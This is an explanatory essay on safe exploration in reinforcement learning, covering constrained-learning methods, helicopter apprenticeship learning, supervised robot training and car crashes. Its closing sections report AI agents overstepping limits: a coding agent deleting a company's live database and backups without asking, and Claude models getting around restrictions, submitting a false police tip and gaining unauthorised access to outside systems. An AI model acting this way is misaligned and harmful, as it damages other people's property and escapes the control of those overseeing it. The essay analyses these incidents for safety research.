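In the hardest version of the researchers' own test, two algorithms, CPO and WCSAC, had the same overall rate of unsafe steps, 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO scored 0.20 on the new measure and WCSAC scored 0.50. Each attempt lasted 50 steps, so these scores correspond to about 10 and about 25 unsafe steps in a row.

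The measure can mislead on its own. TRPO-Lagrangian got some of the lowest scores because it ignored the limit and took the shortest route through the forbidden area, so each stay was brief. The measure also suits harm that builds up over time, such as overheating, better than it suits catastrophes. A helicopter crash takes one step, so it would count as the shortest possible run.

### Starting from a cautious policy

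Two methods from 2026 aim to keep the learner within its safety limits throughout training. Both can do so only because the learner starts with a lot of knowledge.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the learner a cautious policy, which might come from a simulator or old recordings, that is already safe but doesn't perform very well. During each attempt, their program, SOOPER, keeps a running total of penalties for unsafe behaviour. Before taking an action of its own, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the penalties still to come if the cautious policy took over right after that action. If the total would reach the limit, the cautious policy takes over at once.

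Suppose the limit is 25 and the program has used up 18. An action with an estimated future cost of 5 would bring the total to 23, so the program may take it. An action with an estimate of 9 would bring it to 27, so the cautious policy takes over. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the lower weight that the method gives to later costs.

The learner does its riskier exploring inside a model of the world that it builds from experience. An imagined attempt ends whenever the cautious policy would have to intervene, and the learner receives only the reward that policy would be expected to earn from that point. This gives the learner an incentive to find better routes that require no intervention. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner stays within the limit in every attempt while its performance approaches the best the limit allows.

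SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks, after its cautious policy had been trained in versions of the tasks with slightly wrong physics. On all five, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training and did at least as well as any competing method that also stayed within the limit. In a further test on a Safety Gym task, the cautious policy was learned from two million recorded steps.

The limit still applies to an average, estimated here from batches of 128 attempts, so individual attempts may have gone wrong. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty is sound, and that the world changes smoothly and by known amounts. The learner also returns to a starting position after each attempt. The remaining problems Wendl and colleagues list include learning without these resets and providing guarantees about particular dangerous situations.

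### Zero violations, given a model that contains the truth

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) set the stricter standard of no violations. They say this standard is almost impossible to meet for a learner with no model of its environment.

Their method, safe equilibrium exploration, therefore starts with a rough model. For each situation and action, the model lists every result that might follow, and the true result must be on the list. The program first works out its feasible zone, the set of situations and actions from which it can stay safe forever whichever of the listed results occurs. It explores that zone completely and replaces each list inside it with the result it observed. Then it shortens the lists outside the zone by assuming, much as the safe-region methods do, that similar actions in similar situations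 have similar results. Shorter lists mean fewer possible disasters, so the feasible zone grows and the program can explore again. It stops when neither the zone nor the model improves further.

Yang and colleagues tried this on three classic control tasks, simplified so that positions and actions came in discrete steps. The program broke no safety constraint in any of them. When pushing an object back and forth along a line, it found all of the zone that a program with perfect knowledge would have found. It found 96 per cent of that zone when steering a unicycle around an obstacle, and 52 per cent with a pendulum.

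In the line and pendulum tasks, the program also received exact information about a small region around the resting position. Without it, the program found only 0.04 per cent of the zone in the line task. These problems are also small. The line task has 6,355 combinations of situation and action. The program has to go through all of them, and its computing time grows as the cube of their number.

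The results depend just as heavily on L, which measures how quickly outcomes can change between similar situations. In the line task the true value was 1.73. The program still found the whole zone when Yang and colleagues set L to 1.90, but only about 1 per cent of it when they set L to 2.00. An engineer who overestimates L by about a sixth may therefore get a program that is safe but can do almost nothing, while one who underestimates it loses the guarantee of safety. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the program finds a useful zone, but never going below the true value, which in most practical problems nobody can calculate exactly.

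## The record from helicopters, robots and deployed AI agents

Abbeel, Coates and Ng explained in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) that no textbook model can accurately predict from a helicopter's measurements how it will fly, so at least part of the model has to come from flight data.

A program could collect that data by exploring on purpose. The E3 algorithm and its later variant, R-max, keep steering the learner towards situations that its model describes badly, until the model is accurate enough to use. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, accepted the mathematics behind E3 but did not think it practical for a helicopter. Both algorithms would steer the helicopter towards crashes, and Abbeel and Ng warned that E3 might cause an explosion in a chemical plant.

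Exploration by a human pilot had already caused their project's first crash. Flying by hand, the pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges to find the helicopter's limits, and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

### Learning aerobatics from a pilot

Abbeel and Ng proposed a loop that starts from a pilot's ordinary flying. A computer records the helicopter's movements and the pilot's control settings. The program uses these recordings to fit a dynamics model that predicts how the helicopter will move next. It works out the best policy for that model and tries it on the real helicopter. If the result is as good as the pilot's flying, the program stops. Otherwise it adds the recording of that flight to its data, fits the model again and repeats.

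By 2010 the group could teach a helicopter a new manoeuvre this way in less than an hour. The pilot first flew for 20 minutes, making sudden changes to each control to show how the helicopter responded. This gave the program a crude model that it used for every manoeuvre. The pilot then demonstrated the desired manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept the best five or so.

The program treated each demonstration as an imperfect attempt at the same intended path. It stretched and squeezed the recordings in time to line them up, then estimated that path. A simple average would not have helped, because the pilot flew at a different pace each time and the average of several paths may be one that no helicopter can fly.

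The program also used the lined-up recordings to learn corrections to the model for each part of the manoeuvre. The crude model left out the effect of the air that the helicopter had stirred up, and in some manoeuvres its vertical acceleration was wrong by as much as three times the acceleration due to gravity. The reward penalised any departure from the intended path.

The helicopters flew loops, flips and rolls on the spot, and landed with the rotor turned only by air flowing through the blades. They also flew complete airshows without pausing between manoeuvres. Abbeel and colleagues report that the helicopters performed as well as the expert pilot, and often better. They also flew "chaos", which many consider the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, after the pilot had demonstrated only flips.

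A machine can learn a great deal from its own flights even if it could crash. But this program started with a person's knowledge of how to fly, and a person had also done the exploring for it by making those sudden changes to the controls.

### Why the program did not have to explore on purpose

Abbeel and Ng proved that, given enough demonstrations, the loop very probably ends with a policy nearly as good as the pilot's, or better. The program never has to take an action just to learn from it.

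The proof depends on how far a policy's predicted score can be from its real one. Suppose a flight lasts H steps and the reward at each step is at most R. Suppose also that the model's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most ε in the situations the policy usually visits, and that the policy leaves those situations with probability at most η. The predicted and real totals then differ by at most

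H²·ε·R + η·H·R

With invented values of H = 100, R = 1, ε = 0.0005 and η = 0.01, the error is at most 5 + 1 = 6 points out of about 100. For a flight twice as long, it could reach 22 points out of 200, because small errors have more time to build up.

The pilot's recordings make the model accurate wherever the pilot usually flies, so its predicted score for the pilot's own policy is about right. The program picks the policy with the highest predicted score, which must be at least as high as the pilot's because the pilot's policy was among the options. If the chosen policy then flies clearly worse than the pilot, the model must have overrated it. Under the formula, a large error is possible only if the policy took the helicopter somewhere the model describes badly. The failed flight therefore provides data from a place where the model was inaccurate. This can happen only a limited number of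 times before no such places are left.

The program does still enter unfamiliar situations, but only because it wrongly expects to do well there.

The pilot does not need to be good, as long as the demonstrations pass through the situations that a good policy would visit. Other assumptions are more demanding. The program must be given the reward in advance. The helicopter's motion must either involve a finite number of situations or follow a fairly simple equation, in which the next state is a weighted sum of known quantities plus some noise. Most importantly for safety, the proof assumes that every flight starts afresh, so a crash loses only the points from that flight. The theorem limits the number of flights that perform poorly, but not how many of them crash.

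The theorem also requires far more demonstrations than were needed in practice. For an invented task with ten situations, two actions, flights of ten steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, the proof requires about 17 trillion demonstrations to come within 1 point of the pilot with 95 per cent confidence. The real helicopters needed about ten per manoeuvre. The theorem explains why the loop can work, but the evidence that it works quickly comes from the flights.

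The claim that this way of learning is safer also comes from experience. Abbeel and Ng wrote that policies which aim for the best result "tend to be more benign" in practice. None of the many dozens of such policies they had flown had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot had before the crash, though this doesn't mean that none had crashed.

### Robots with an operator ready to take over

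Robot arms now learn by trial and error on real equipment, often with a person standing by. In a method called HIL-SERL, an operator watches the arm practise and takes control to correct it, and the program learns from both the corrections and its own attempts. The operator has to intervene often. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, tried the method on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and wiping a whiteboard. The arm succeeded 83.67 per cent of the time on average. The human intervention rate averaged 54.03 per cent and was 76.57 per cent for folding a towel.

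Lin and colleagues gave most of the operator's job to a second program, which repeatedly chooses what controls the arm: the learner, a controller that steers the arm back towards a path from a successful demonstration, or a routine that plans movements from the estimated positions of the objects. During training, this program sometimes chooses at random, using the epsilon-greedy rule. Choosing randomly among these three should be far less dangerous than sending the arm a random motor command, since two of them are already based on human knowledge of the task.

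Too much help would stop the learner from improving, so the second program regularly leaves it to work alone for a short stretch. The stretches get longer after several successes in a row and shorter if the arm strays too far or someone has to stop it for safety. The operator can still override everything. With this arrangement, average success rose to 89.67 per cent and the human intervention rate fell to 0.77 per cent.

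These figures measure success and human effort, not breakages. Mistakes in these tasks are also easy to undo, since someone can lay a badly folded towel flat again. And an operator who rarely has to step in may not be ready when needed.

### Car crashes and the people who were supposed to prevent them

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) turn that last difficulty into an objection to how AI researchers think about safe exploration. They look at two fatal crashes involving companies that improved their software with data from cars on public roads. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to tell the truck's white side from the sky. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian.

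News reports concentrated on these engineering failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board put more weight on the people and organisations around the cars. Uber's test driver had been looking at a phone throughout the trip. Uber's managers could check drivers' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and the board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have overridden the system at any time but relied on it too much. Tesla monitored how drivers handled the steering wheel to check that they were paying attention, but this did not work well.

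Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers pay too much attention to what a developer can control inside the system, such as its reward or training. Both products were effectively being tested in public, and their makers should have expected them to fail. On this view, the more important questions are whether anyone was really supervising the cars and what justified putting other road users at risk.

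This is a good objection to any method that assumes its human supervisor will respond when needed. For example, the guarantees for learners with a mentor assume that the mentor answers every request for help. The Tesla driver had a similar role and full power to intervene, but did not act in time.

Both companies needed attentive drivers because their software could not yet recognise certain dangers, and better management would not have fixed that technical problem. The companies were learning from experience by putting unfinished cars on the road and collecting the data, but the crashes were not exploration in the strict sense, since neither car was trying out an action to see what would happen.

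### A coding agent that deleted a company's database

Software agents built on language models raise a similar question. They carry out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files or using websites, and their mistakes can affect other people's property.

An AI agent made such a mistake in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, had given a routine task to an agent in the coding tool Cursor, which was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that its login details did not match. Without asking anyone, it used a single command to delete the live database the business depended on and every backup, which took nine seconds.

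Crane described the episode in a long post on X on 25 April, and the story spread widely. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for *Good Morning America*, Leib (2026) wrote that the business was disrupted for 30 hours. Crane and the company's infrastructure provider both said the data had since been restored, Leib reported.

The deletion was not a catastrophe in the sense used here, because somebody repaired it. That was fortunate, since the agent had also deleted the backups, which are the usual way to undo such a mistake.

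The agent had also been given written safety rules, and it later said it had broken all of them. Like the gridworld robot that ignored its distance from the water, it had a warning that did not control its actions. A lock in the database software that required a person's confirmation before any deletion would have worked regardless of what the agent concluded about its task, much as a hard-coded climb takes over from a helicopter's policy near the ground.

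### Tests that reached real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a wider range of cases. During tests and internal use, Claude models acted on real websites and servers in ways nobody intended. They exploited a software flaw, submitted a form they should not have, and got around restrictions on data or their own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

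In one case, on 18 July, a model had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site, it submitted a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and went no further, but that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. The harm was small, but the model could not withdraw the form after submitting it.

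Anthropic traces most of the cases to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026).

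Four more serious incidents had come to light earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A simulator makes mistakes harmless only if it is sealed off, and a configuration error had left these models on the open internet.

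### Whether the agents were exploring

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents were being trained at the time. The PocketOS agent was a finished product working for a customer, and such a model does not modify itself as it works. Anthropic's October cases come from evaluations, which measure a model's behavior, and from internal use. It is less clear whether similar incidents happened during training, because Anthropic was still reviewing the reinforcement learning environments in which Claude has internet access. An earlier scan that included training environments found nothing else as serious as the four security incidents, but there may have been milder cases.

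As far as anyone can tell, these agents took whatever action looked most likely to finish the task. That is closer to exploitation, so they were not exploring in the technical sense.

This matters for Abbeel and Ng's observation that policies aiming for the best result tend to be benign. The reward in their helicopter work encouraged safe behavior by keeping the helicopters close to a path that a skilled pilot had already shown to be flyable. But an agent whose only goal is to finish a task has an incentive to try something unfamiliar when it meets an obstacle. The safety proof for Mentee has a similar gap, since it covers only exploration.

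The comparison with safe exploration does hold in other respects. The agents acted on uncertain beliefs in places where nobody could count on a reset. At PocketOS, asking a person first would probably have prevented the harm, but the agent would have had to recognise that it needed help. The mentor proofs assume that an agent can do this.

Anthropic itself was also learning by trial and error. It ran its models, found out what went wrong and changed the training, much as the helicopter program added each failed flight to its data. Some of the mistakes affected outsiders, including a police department that had not agreed to take part.

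### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Incident reports rarely show how often agents do such things. PocketOS is a single case that became famous because it went badly, and nobody counts the routine tasks that agents complete without trouble. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate from it.

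Even a very large number of transcripts may not give a reliable incident rate. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further security incidents and found only the four it already knew about, or about one in 120 million. But the first stage of the scan, which searched for signs of internet access, passed on only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. In most of the others, the model probably had no chance to do anything outside the test. An earlier, smaller search had also missed one of the four incidents.

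The total number of runs is known for one test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and found that it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21 per cent, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off, so the figure can't be applied to an agent doing routine work on a company's database.
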